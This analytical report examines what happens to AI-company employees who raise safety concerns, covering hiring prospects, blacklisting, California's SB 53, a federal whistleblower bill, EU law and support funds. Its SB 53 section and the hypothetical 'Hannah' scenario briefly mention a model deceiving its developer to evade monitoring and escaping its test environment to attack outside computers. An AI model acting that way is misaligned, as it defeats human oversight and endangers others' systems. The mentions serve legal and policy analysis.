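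AI researchers are also scarcer and much better paid than most people in these studies. The whistleblowers in the court-based study had incomes of about $75,000 before they sued, judging by their neighbourhoods. Scarcity should help a dismissed researcher find work sooner, but she would lose far more pay for each month without it. A mid-level OpenAI researcher might earn $1 million a year, so she would lose $1.1 million in pay over a gap of 1.1 years. She would probably have more savings than a drug-company sales representative, so a larger loss might do less damage to her life.

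The small number of frontier companies makes a bad reputation more damaging. Beri and Baker expect AI whistleblowers to face high costs because their careers are lucrative and their industry is close-knit. Their evidence that the industry is close-knit is mainly Leopold Aschenbrenner's description of AI gossip in San Francisco. Someone shut out of four or five companies could lose access to the best-paid jobs in the field. But she might still find work at a university, an ordinary technology company or a safety non-profit, which is a better fallback than many of the drug-company insiders had.

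These figures therefore don't mean that an AI employee who raises a concern has a 60% or 80% chance of being punished. The order of events in the studies is a better guide. Most of the insiders complained internally, got nowhere and then went further, and much of the retaliation seems to have come before they went outside the organization. They have little in common with an AI employee making a first complaint to a receptive manager, and much more with one whose complaint was rejected and who is deciding whether to repeat it to someone more senior.

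## How do employers view a record of safety work or public criticism?

AI safety employers value technical work at a safety non-profit, and frontier companies have hired people who did it. At least one has also hired a researcher who had just publicly criticised a competitor. There is much less evidence about people who have reported their own employer, and the most relevant experiment was a laboratory game.

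### What a safety non-profit adds to a CV

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, did much to popularize the idea of career capital. It encourages people to judge an early job partly by the career capital they will gain from it. Its *How to get good at something useful* recommends startups, where people learn to do whatever needs doing and can advance without waiting for someone senior to retire. Many safety non-profits are also small and growing quickly, so they offer some of the same advantages. But 80,000 Hours adds that the technology sector respects startup experience, and a recruiter may not give the same respect to a charity they have never heard of.

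80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* covers jobs that recruit and train people for the field. It lists "relatively weak career capital outside AI safety" as one drawback of these jobs, though it says they teach lasting social and entrepreneurial skills. The warning is more credible because 80,000 Hours wants more people to take these jobs.

Some parts of the career capital gained from this experience transfer better than others. A researcher who learned to train and test models at a non-profit can do the same at a bank. Her reputation transfers less well, because the bank's recruiter probably doesn't know her managers or her papers. Her weaker reputation matters more if *The career and the community* (2019) is right that people often become influential through their career capital in general and not mainly through particular skills.

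Even within AI, some jobs are hard to move into from a non-profit. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for aspiring AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that frontier companies separate safety research from the job of building safety methods into products. They fill the product jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. A non-profit researcher may therefore be well prepared for a company's research team but not for its product teams.

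One former fellow, who had been a machine-learning engineer, told MATS that staying in that job would plausibly have made them a better engineer because the technical problems were harder.

### Where trainees went next

The best data on later jobs come from MATS's surveys of its own alumni. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes responded, 46% of the total. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment (making models do what people intend) or control (containing them if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

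People who are doing well may be more likely to answer such a survey. The 78% of respondents who were still doing alignment work were about 56 people, out of roughly 157 alumni. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents had stayed in the field, to 90%, if all of them had. In a 2026 notice, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly on AI safety or security.

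So people who train for AI safety can usually stay in it. These figures don't show whether they could leave, because they include both people who want to stay and people who can't get another job. Only three alumni in the 2024 report said they worked on AI capabilities, and two of them had joined Anthropic's pretraining team, according to MATS. That work is mainstream and highly paid, but Anthropic is the frontier company with the closest ties to the safety field.

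Results were less encouraging for fellows who stayed on for an extension of the spring 2024 programme. By December, 17% had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded, even though these fellows had a respected programme on their CVs and had criticised nobody. The group was small (perhaps 18 people, judging by the percentages), and five months is a short time to judge a career.

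MATS is also very selective. It made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 programme from about 2,200 applications, or one for every 18 applicants. Its alumni had already passed this selection before they trained there, so the programme can't be the only reason employers later hire them. Alumni do seem to think that its endorsement matters. In a voluntary survey in 2025, 32 told MATS that the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, and 21 that a mentor's reference had helped.

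Some people have moved from non-profits to other kinds of employer. Evan Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety non-profit, before he joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a research non-profit and then became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

Universities are harder to move to, because they hire mainly on published papers. In the 2024 survey, 68% of alumni had published alignment research, but the most common form was a LessWrong post, which few academic hiring committees would give much weight. A researcher who may want to return to a university would probably do better at a non-profit that lets its staff write for conferences and journals.

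### Technical work is easier to judge than campaigning

The people MATS Research interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on the word of a trusted colleague who had. They gave ordinary academic references little weight, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They were cautious because senior researchers have little time to supervise anyone, and a bad hire wastes it.

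A technical researcher without the right contacts can still show an employer the quality of their work. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that one MATS mentor gives applicants a ten-hour research task and asks them to present their findings. A sceptical company can set a similar task or read the candidate's code.

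Campaigners are much harder to test. Dozens of people can plausibly claim some credit for a bill that passes, and even a very good campaigner may have no results after two years' work if the bill fails. For policy jobs, MATS Research found that employers most wanted direct experience of government. They also valued people who could build relationships with opponents and accept partial wins. Someone who had negotiated the wording of a bill could demonstrate these skills more easily than someone known mainly for protests. This finding is less certain because MATS Research spoke to fewer policy employers than technical ones.

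Campaigners learn skills that are in short supply. According to 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*, hiring managers say they struggle to find experienced people who care about AI safety and can manage teams or lead communications. But the shortage doesn't necessarily make the field easy to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* collected the views of 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who described the move as the most complicated career transition they had made.

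A frontier AI company might also count past campaigning against a candidate, particularly if they had campaigned for a law it opposed. Or it might want to hire someone whom legislators trust. Without evidence about how often either happens, it is safer to assume that campaigning will rule a candidate out of some jobs at AI companies, and that technical research will rule them out of fewer.

### What well-known critics did next

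Several people who left Google or OpenAI in public disputes have since had successful careers. OpenAI fired Pavel Izmailov alongside Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov wasn't known as a critic, but the table includes him because his case helps show how an accusation of leaking affects a researcher's prospects. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked when the dismissals became public.

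| Person | Left | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, December 2020 | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, a non-profit |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google, February 2021 | Joined Hugging Face later that year |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded an investment firm |
| Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI, April 2024 | Worked at Anthropic and became a professor at New York University |
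| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic |

Leike is the clearest example of a frontier company hiring a public critic. Anthropic announced his new job less than two weeks after he left OpenAI, and by January 2026 he was co-leading its alignment science work, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution. But Leike's complaint, that OpenAI neglected safety, was close to Anthropic's reason for existing, and a company takes little risk by hiring someone who has criticised its main competitor. Hiring someone who had criticised the company itself would be more impressive.

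Izmailov's move suggests that an unproven accusation of leaking doesn't necessarily keep a good researcher out of a rival company. It's only one case, and he had rare skills.

Gebru, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo all started their own organisations. Gebru raised money from charitable foundations and Aschenbrenner from investors, so a famous critic can attract funding. Aschenbrenner has done best financially, with his firm managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Their success doesn't show whether a frontier company would have hired them, since they may never have applied.

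It's too early to judge how the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 will fare, but they have a strong professional reputation outside the company. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who credits Balesni and Korbak as lead authors of an "extremely influential" paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. thezvi also observed that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the dispute believed the researchers.

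OpenAI's allegation that the three mishandled sensitive information could hurt them more than their opinions do. Evaluators such as METR need AI companies to trust their staff with secrets, so even a sympathetic non-profit might hesitate to put one of them on a project inside OpenAI. But METR hired Ryan Greenblatt despite OpenAI's reported suspicion of him, and OpenAI still agreed to work with METR.

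### Why most employees can't rely on these examples

Everyone in the table was already a prominent or highly skilled researcher. Employers could read their work and didn't need a former manager to vouch for them. Potential employers and donors also learned from press coverage of their departures that they were available.

A junior researcher depends far more on references than a senior one. If she has worked for only one manager and then criticises his project, she may lose the only reference that the people MATS Research interviewed would have taken seriously. Employers in this field choose so carefully that even a lukewarm reply to a recruiter's message would be enough to hurt her chances.

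Administrative staff, such as office managers and recruiters, may see wrongdoing that researchers miss, but they have no influential papers to point to and many other people can do their jobs. Their advantage is that they can look for work outside AI, where fewer employers will know or care about the dispute.

A reputation for criticism can do more harm to visa holders because they have less time to find a new job. Suppose a dismissed engineer has a 25% chance each month of getting a suitable offer, and a reputation for criticism halves it to 12.5%. A citizen's average search would grow from four months to eight, which is unpleasant but manageable with savings. An H-1B worker generally has only 60 days, and her chance of finding a job in that time would fall from 44% to 23%, so without another visa she would probably have to leave the country.

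Kidd said there would always be jobs in AI safety for the best people, and that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. An employer that can't fill its vacancies has a good reason to overlook a past dispute. But he also said that organisations with money to hire often find that applicants aren't good enough. These organisations can easily turn down a borderline applicant who seems likely to cause trouble.

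### An experiment on people who report lies

Employers might avoid people who have reported misconduct, even when the report was accurate. Reuben and Stephenson (2013), in *Nobody likes a rat*, tested a similar idea in a laboratory game. Group members could lie for personal gain, and the others could report a liar, which led to a penalty. The groups stayed fixed in one version of the game, while in the other members had a say in who joined.

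In the fixed groups, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. Suppose, for illustration, that a liar gains $4 if the lie succeeds and loses $6 if someone reports it. If the chance of a report is *p*, the average gain from lying is 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 40%. Lying can therefore be unprofitable even if some people don't report lies.

The results were very different when groups could choose their members. These groups generally shunned people who had reported lies, which made it easier for dishonest groups to form. Even groups in which nobody was lying shunned them. This is the most worrying result for whistleblowers, because it suggests that an employer with nothing to hide might also turn them away. The honest groups may have disliked disloyalty, worried about false accusations, or wanted to keep the option of lying later.

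The game leaves out most of what matters in hiring. A real employer also cares whether a candidate can do the job, and might accept some friction to get an excellent engineer. The people choosing in the game could be reported next themselves, whereas a company's owners may want someone who will catch a dishonest colleague. This difference matters less in practice because applicants usually have to impress their future managers and teammates rather than the owners.

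The experiment also concerned lies told for personal gain, so players could agree on what counted as misconduct. But an AI researcher who reports that a test was inadequate may be reporting a colleague's honest judgement. Future colleagues could find that more threatening than a report of fraud, or they could see it as a normal part of safety work. The experiment is decent evidence that people can dislike those who report others, even when the reports are useful, but it can't show how often an AI company would reject someone for having made a report.

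### What is known about blacklisting

People use "blacklisting" for several practices. A company may mark a former employee as someone it won't rehire, which many companies do for various reasons. A former manager may warn a friend at another company. Or several employers may share a list of people to avoid, which is the most serious practice and the easiest to prove if someone finds the list.

Outside AI, construction companies in Britain have checked job applicants against files that, in some cases, recorded a worker's complaints about safety on building sites. In 2009, the country's data protection regulator raided the firm that kept the files, the Consulting Association, and found records on about 3,200 workers. More than 40 companies had used the firm.

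Technology companies have also made secret agreements about hiring. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over promises not to recruit each other's staff. The case shows that large Californian companies can coordinate on hiring for years without their employees finding out, although these companies weren't trying to punish critics.

No comparable list of AI critics has come to light. The whistleblowers who said they had seen written proof of blacklisting worked mostly in other industries. In AI, the public evidence is mainly people describing what they fear. Joshua Achiam at OpenAI and Sofia Liguori at Google DeepMind described their fears under their own names, which makes their statements good evidence of fear, but neither described an employer turning someone away.

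Stories about unnamed researchers who lost an offer after a critical post are even weaker evidence. If a company rejects 98 of every 100 applicants, a critic it turns down can't infer much from the rejection, because it would probably have rejected her anyway. She may be right that her criticism was the reason, but she would need an email or a witness to show it.

Informal damage to a person's reputation is more likely than an organised blacklist, and much harder to prove. Any recruiter who searches for the names of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed can find the company's public accusations against them. Word of mouth could also hurt less famous people, because so many employers in this field ask someone they know about a candidate.

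### Political suspicion in government hiring

Government jobs carry another risk, because a new administration can distrust the people or companies that its predecessor worked with. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. The department replaced him within days.

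A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* also cites reports that the reason was his past job at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The accounts disagree on whether he had formally started the job.

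If the press reports are right, Burns lost the post because he had worked at Anthropic, not because of a general bar on people with safety backgrounds. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because Anthropic employs so many safety researchers. The administration had also distanced itself from the word "safety" in 2025, when it removed the word from the centre's name and added "innovation".

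Non-profit connections can attract suspicion too. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny, an adviser in President Biden's White House, used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a non-profit that a major investor in Anthropic had funded. Some people called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Concern about who pays for government advice is legitimate, whatever the motives behind it. But a connection that helped staff get a job under one president could count against them under the next.

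This selectiveness may be hurting the government. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, with no public explanation. In November, the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### How to test AI employers directly

None of this evidence shows how AI employers choose between candidates who differ only in their record of safety work or criticism. The alumni data don't separate the effect of the record from the ability of the people who have it, and the famous cases involve only people whom many employers already wanted.

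Economists often study discrimination by sending employers invented applications that are identical except for one detail. This method would work badly for studying how frontier AI companies treat applicants who have criticized the industry publicly. If criticism cut the chance of an interview from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 applications of each type to detect the difference reliably. The handful of frontier companies would soon notice hundreds of unknown applicants, and invented applicants would have no trusted colleague to recommend them.

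A better study would ask hiring managers to rate invented profiles and promise to use their ratings to recommend real job seekers to them, which would give them a reason to answer honestly. If 200 managers rated 20 profiles each, the study would produce 4,000 ratings. Because some managers are stricter than others, researchers could compare ratings by the same manager. An organisation such as MATS would be well placed to run the study because it already sends candidates to many of these employers.

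The profiles should vary at random between ordinary industry work, technical research at a non-profit and campaigning. Separately, some candidates should have criticised a former employer in public, and others should have reported it to a regulator. The study should vary whether the former employer accused the candidate of mishandling secrets, because managers might not mind criticism but still refuse to hire a suspected leaker. It should also vary seniority, visa status and whether a former manager provides a good reference.

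Managers might still rate a critic politely and then hire someone else. To check this, researchers could compare the careers over time of people who signed the 2026 petition for slower AI development with those of colleagues in similar jobs who didn't. This couldn't prove that signing caused any gap, because the signers may have differed from the others in ambition or savings. But the petition had more than a thousand signers in many different jobs, so researchers would learn much more about ordinary employees than they could from lists of famous departures.

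## How much do laws and outside support reduce the risk?

An AI employee in California who reports a broken law to a manager or a government body has decent legal protection. Someone who reports a danger that is still legal has much less, and someone who posts about it has almost none. Even good protection mostly compensates people long after they lose their jobs, so free lawyers and emergency money matter too.

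A hypothetical employee, Hannah, shows where the gaps are. She works for a frontier AI company in San Francisco, testing whether new models could escape its control. She comes to believe that a model the company is about to use internally could break out of its test environment and attack outside computers. The company has followed its published safety policy and hasn't misled anyone, so it has broken no law. Her manager thinks she's exaggerating.

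### Telling a manager

California's general whistleblower law won't help Hannah, because it protects only people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, goes further for some employees of frontier companies. It covers an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

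Hannah's job clearly fits the definition, but a software engineer who happened to find the same problem might not qualify. LawAI, a legal think tank, expects the definition to include most staff whose work relates to safety, but warns in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that a court could read it much more narrowly.

Hannah must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, though she doesn't have to prove that the disaster will happen. SB 53 defines a catastrophic danger as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. If she expects an attack that does $300 million of damage and injures nobody, SB 53 doesn't protect her. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without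 meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

She can report to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate. Frontier companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let her report anonymously. They have to update her every month and share reports with their directors every quarter, except any director she has accused. But she may not stay anonymous. If only five people ran the test, her manager can guess who complained, and LawAI points out that nothing explicitly prohibits a company from trying to find out.

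### Telling a regulator

SB 53 also protects Hannah if she goes to the Attorney General or a "federal authority". Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law for not saying whether it means California's Attorney General or the U.S. Attorney General. This hardly matters, since the U.S. Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. The bigger problem is that a member of Congress may not count as one, so Hannah should see a lawyer before she writes to a senator.

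The Attorney General might do nothing with Hannah's report, because the office has no clear mandate to act when a company hasn't broken a law. A good lawyer would therefore look for a violation first. SB 53 requires large frontier companies to follow their own published safety frameworks. If Hannah's company had skipped a test it had promised in its framework, any employee could report that to the state, regardless of their job or how small the danger was.

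Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of these reports every year. The summaries should give the first official indication of how many people use the law.

### Telling anyone else, or leaving

SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside researchers, even those at a respected evaluator such as METR, so the company could fire Hannah for describing its model to them. Contact with outsiders was part of the dispute over the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI. Talking to her own lawyer is much safer because those conversations are privileged.

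SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect a public post either, even if the danger is imminent. Another California law bars employers from controlling employees' political activity, so a post urging legislators to regulate AI may be safer than one describing the model. Neither law would excuse her from a confidentiality agreement.

If Hannah resigns, SB 53 should stop an exit agreement from barring her report to the Attorney General, but it doesn't stop the agreement from barring public criticism. It also doesn't mention former employees or cancelled shares. If the company excluded her from a tender offer after she left, she would have to persuade a court that this was retaliation and that the law still covered her.

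### How SB 53 became so narrow

Early drafts of California's SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among changes meant to address opponents' objections. The San Francisco Public Press reported that dozens of lines changed between 2 and 5 September 2025. The removal of contractors matters because frontier companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

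Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft of SB 53, told the paper that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that companies had trade secrets to protect. Encode is hardly an industry ally, since OpenAI had subpoenaed it that summer. But SB 53 protects only reports to managers and government bodies, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, so it's hard to see how protecting a contractor who writes to the Attorney General would give a secret to a competitor.

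Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said he couldn't recall the reasons for the late changes. He described protecting reports about practices that may be lawful as a bold new step. The San Francisco Public Press points out that laws covering U.S. airlines and railways have protected such reports for years.

The paper overstates the problem when it says employees have almost no protection until harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that list determines which employees the law covers. A separate clause sets out what they can report, including a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

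### The federal bill

As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors in any job who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Hannah's $300 million cyberattack could qualify, and she could report it to any member of Congress. LawAI later assessed the bill and found that it met almost all of the group's criteria for a good whistleblower law.

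Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists earlier whistleblower laws for particular industries, including one for nuclear workers in 1978. AI staff at private companies currently have very little federal protection. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover employees of publicly traded companies, but only if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the financial regulator's rules. To be covered, Hannah would need evidence that her company had misled investors about the danger.

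An employee who won under the federal bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require private arbitration, a requirement that SB 53 still allows. She would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take her case to a jury if the department hadn't decided within 180 days.

The bill gives a whistleblower up to six years to sue, but it borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law with a 90-day deadline. Someone who relied on the six years might miss the deadline for filing a complaint, which comes first.

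According to Legal 500, Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Sayidali and colleagues thought the bill's best chance was a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and a Democratic colleague had proposed in June to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence bill was still under negotiation at the start of December, but doesn't mention the amendment. There was no sign by 4 December that either version had become law.

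If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which needn't hurt the bill's chances, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats. Its protections could also be added to one of the three larger AI bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

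### Reports about the EU's AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that does too little about a danger may therefore be breaking the law in the EU, even if it is breaking no law in California.

The directive protects contractors, shareholders, board members, former employees, and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. The European Commission's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel.

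Hannah could use that channel from San Francisco, but she probably couldn't enforce the directive against an American employer. Many of the companies' European researchers can't rely on it either, because they work in London or Zurich, which are outside the EU.

| What Hannah does | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU law, if she worked in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager | Protected if the danger is catastrophic | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach |
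| Tells a regulator | Protected on the same condition | Protected on the same condition | Protected on the same condition |
| Tells an outside researcher | Not protected | Not protected | Usually not protected |
| Posts publicly | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger |
| Resigns, then reports | Unclear | Protected | Protected |

### Five years to get a hearing

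A case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows how slowly a whistleblower's claim can move. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, describes a technology specialist who joined the department in October 2020 to help speed up decisions on disability benefits. The department's AI tool was supposed to save three to five days per benefits claim. In March 2021, he told his supervisor that it was making wrong predictions. He analyzed 716,000 benefits claims and found that the tool delayed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

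The department approved a blog post he wrote about the problems, then put the tool back into use without changing the underlying model. He complained to the chief technology officer in May. In July the department withdrew the tool because it probably didn't reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the specialist's contract. The specialist lost his job on 7 July 2021 with a rating of "Fully Successful".

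The board that hears federal employees' appeals dismissed his case without deciding whether the department had retaliated. On 22 September 2026, more than five years after he lost his job, an appeals court reversed the dismissal. The court decided only that his allegations of gross mismanagement were serious enough for the board to hear.

He still has to show that his warnings contributed to his removal, and the close timing will help him. The department can then defeat the claim with clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him anyway. SB 53 sets the same demanding standard for employers. Hannah wouldn't have to prove that her report was the main reason the company fired her.

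### What winning can't repair

Suppose Hannah earns a $400,000 salary, the company fires her, and she is out of work for a year. Under the federal bill she could win $800,000 plus interest. But if the money took four years to arrive and she had enough savings for six months, she might have had to leave the field, or the country, long before then.

Lawyers disagree about how much a whistleblower could win under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered staff can claim damages for any harm. Luskin says the law doesn't spell out compensation or back pay. It does provide for legal fees and court orders, and it leaves other California remedies in place, so a court will probably have to settle the question. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which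 is trivial for a frontier company.

SB 53's most useful remedy may be a temporary court order, because it could restore Hannah's job while the case continues. A judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the law passed, called this a "layoff shield" that would let an employee with a weak claim delay her dismissal for months. That could happen, but the risk is limited because a company can still dismiss her for unrelated conduct. Six months of Hannah's salary would be $200,000, which a company with revenue above $500 million can easily afford.

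A court cannot order a different company to hire a whistleblower. The federal bill would bar her old employer from blacklisting her, but a recruiter who reads about the dispute and chooses someone else would break neither law.

### Advice and emergency money

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a small non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. It has offered a service called Third Opinion, which helps them put a technical question to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This would suit Hannah before she reports anything, because an expert could tell her whether her fear is reasonable. AIWI also campaigns for a stronger version of the federal bill.

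Other organizations help whistleblowers across many industries. The Signals Network supports people in prominent technology cases, and Whistleblower Aid provides free lawyers. In Britain, the charity Protect gives free confidential advice to about 3,000 people a year.

There seems to be no public total for the money set aside to defend AI whistleblowers. If a contested case costs $150,000, a $1 million fund could pay for only six. SB 53 lets a court make the company pay the employee's legal fees, but only after she wins. A lawyer might instead work for a share of the damages, which is easier to arrange for a highly paid researcher than for an office manager.

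Emergency grants are most useful to people with little savings. A $20,000 grant is about a week's pay for a researcher on $1 million a year, but it could cover several months' rent for someone whose salary has just stopped.

An employee's confidential messages with an adviser generally aren't legally privileged unless the adviser is a lawyer or works for one, so a company that sues could demand them. OpenAI's subpoenas to small non-profits suggest that this risk is real. Hannah should therefore speak to a lawyer first, and let the lawyer bring in other advisers.

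### Paying whistleblowers a share of penalties

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers whistleblowers rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers generally receive 15–30% of what the government recovers.

Rewards can offset a lost career, and they attract lawyers who will work for a share of the money. They also seem to encourage more people to report. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where False Claims Act rewards are common, but only 14% in other industries. Health-care companies differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

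Some AI cases already qualify for a reward. Legal 500 gives the example of "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. The SEC has settled AI washing charges against two investment advisers. If Hannah's company told investors that it had fixed a flaw when it hadn't, she might be eligible for a reward.

Britain's main financial regulators rejected rewards for whistleblowers in 2014, saying there was no evidence that they led to more or better reports. They also worried about malicious claims and about people waiting for the wrongdoing to grow before reporting it. Paying only when the government collects a penalty discourages baseless claims. Waiting is a bigger concern in AI, because an employee who reports a flaw early may prevent the offence and earn nothing. The SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay, which gives people less reason to wait. Britain's tax authority introduced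 a reward scheme in 2025.

Rewards are a poor fit for Hannah's problem. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of one penalty would be at most $300,000, less than four months' pay for a researcher on $1 million a year. There is also no penalty to share if the company has broken no law.

A fund that replaced part of a dismissed employee's salary while her case was pending would help her more. It could pay whether or not the state fined the company, though someone would have to judge claims quickly and reject the weak ones.

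## How do people decide whether to stay, leave or speak?

An employee who thinks their AI company is being reckless can keep quiet, argue with colleagues, resign, go public or report the danger to a regulator. The best choice depends heavily on how likely speaking up is to change anything. People can usually only guess at that, so it makes sense to start with steps they can undo, unless the danger is too urgent. Savings and immigration status affect how much risk a person can bear, and signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than writing one alone.

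### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who see an organisation getting worse can leave it (exit) or complain and try to improve it (voice). In his account, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain. The account fits customers better than employees, because a manager may see a complaint as disloyal, and a loyal employee may therefore say nothing.

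| Choice | Hirschman's term | What the employee can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Often loyalty, sometimes fear | She can speak later, unless the harm comes first |
| Argue inside | Voice | She can drop the matter, but managers will remember who raised it |
| Leave quietly | Exit | She can still speak later if she hasn't promised not to, but she may never regain her access or lapsed shares |
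| Leave and speak | Exit and voice | She can correct a public statement but can't make people forget it |
| Report to a regulator | Voice | She can stop cooperating, but the regulator keeps her report |

Arguing inside the company is usually a sensible first step because it leaves the other choices open. But it identifies the employee, which may make a later anonymous report useless. It also takes time, and a month of internal discussion matters far more if the company plans to release a model next week than if it plans to release one next year.

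Managers learn that something is wrong when people leave, but people who speak up can also say what it is. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the public school loses the people best able to explain what went wrong. An AI company could lose its internal critics in the same way if its most careful researchers left.

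Departures can also encourage people who stay to speak out. Hirschman later acknowledged that this happened in East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Something similar may have happened on a tiny scale when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, publicly agreed with him the next day.

### Comparing the value of speaking with its cost

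A simple expected-value comparison favours speaking if

*p* × *V* > (*q*₁ × *L*₁) + (*q*₂ × *L*₂) + …

Here *p* is the chance that speaking causes a change that would not otherwise happen, and *V* is the value of that change. Each *q* is the chance of a particular loss, and the matching *L* is its size.

Take Hannah, the imaginary tester who fears that her company's model will attack outside computers and do $300 million of damage. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of this happening unless someone fixes the model, a fix is worth $30 million on average. These are her guesses about what reporting could cost her:

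| Loss | Chance | Size | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal and a year without pay | 20% | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Legal bills | 5% | $150,000 | $7,500 |
| Worse-paid jobs later | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | | | $147,500 |

If Hannah's report has a 1% chance of getting the model fixed, its expected value is $300,000, about twice the expected cost. If the chance is 0.3%, the value falls to $90,000, and by this measure she should keep quiet. The break-even chance is about 0.5%. Hannah can't tell 0.3% from 1% in advance, so she can't decide from this calculation alone. She can use it to work out what to find out, such as whether the regulator has acted on similar reports.

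The comparison also counts a dollar of damage to strangers the same as a dollar she loses herself. If she gives her own losses ten times as much weight, perhaps because she has children to support, the report needs about a 5% chance of success to be worth making. And the comparison leaves out the fact that if the company dismisses her, it loses a tester who might have caught the next dangerous model.

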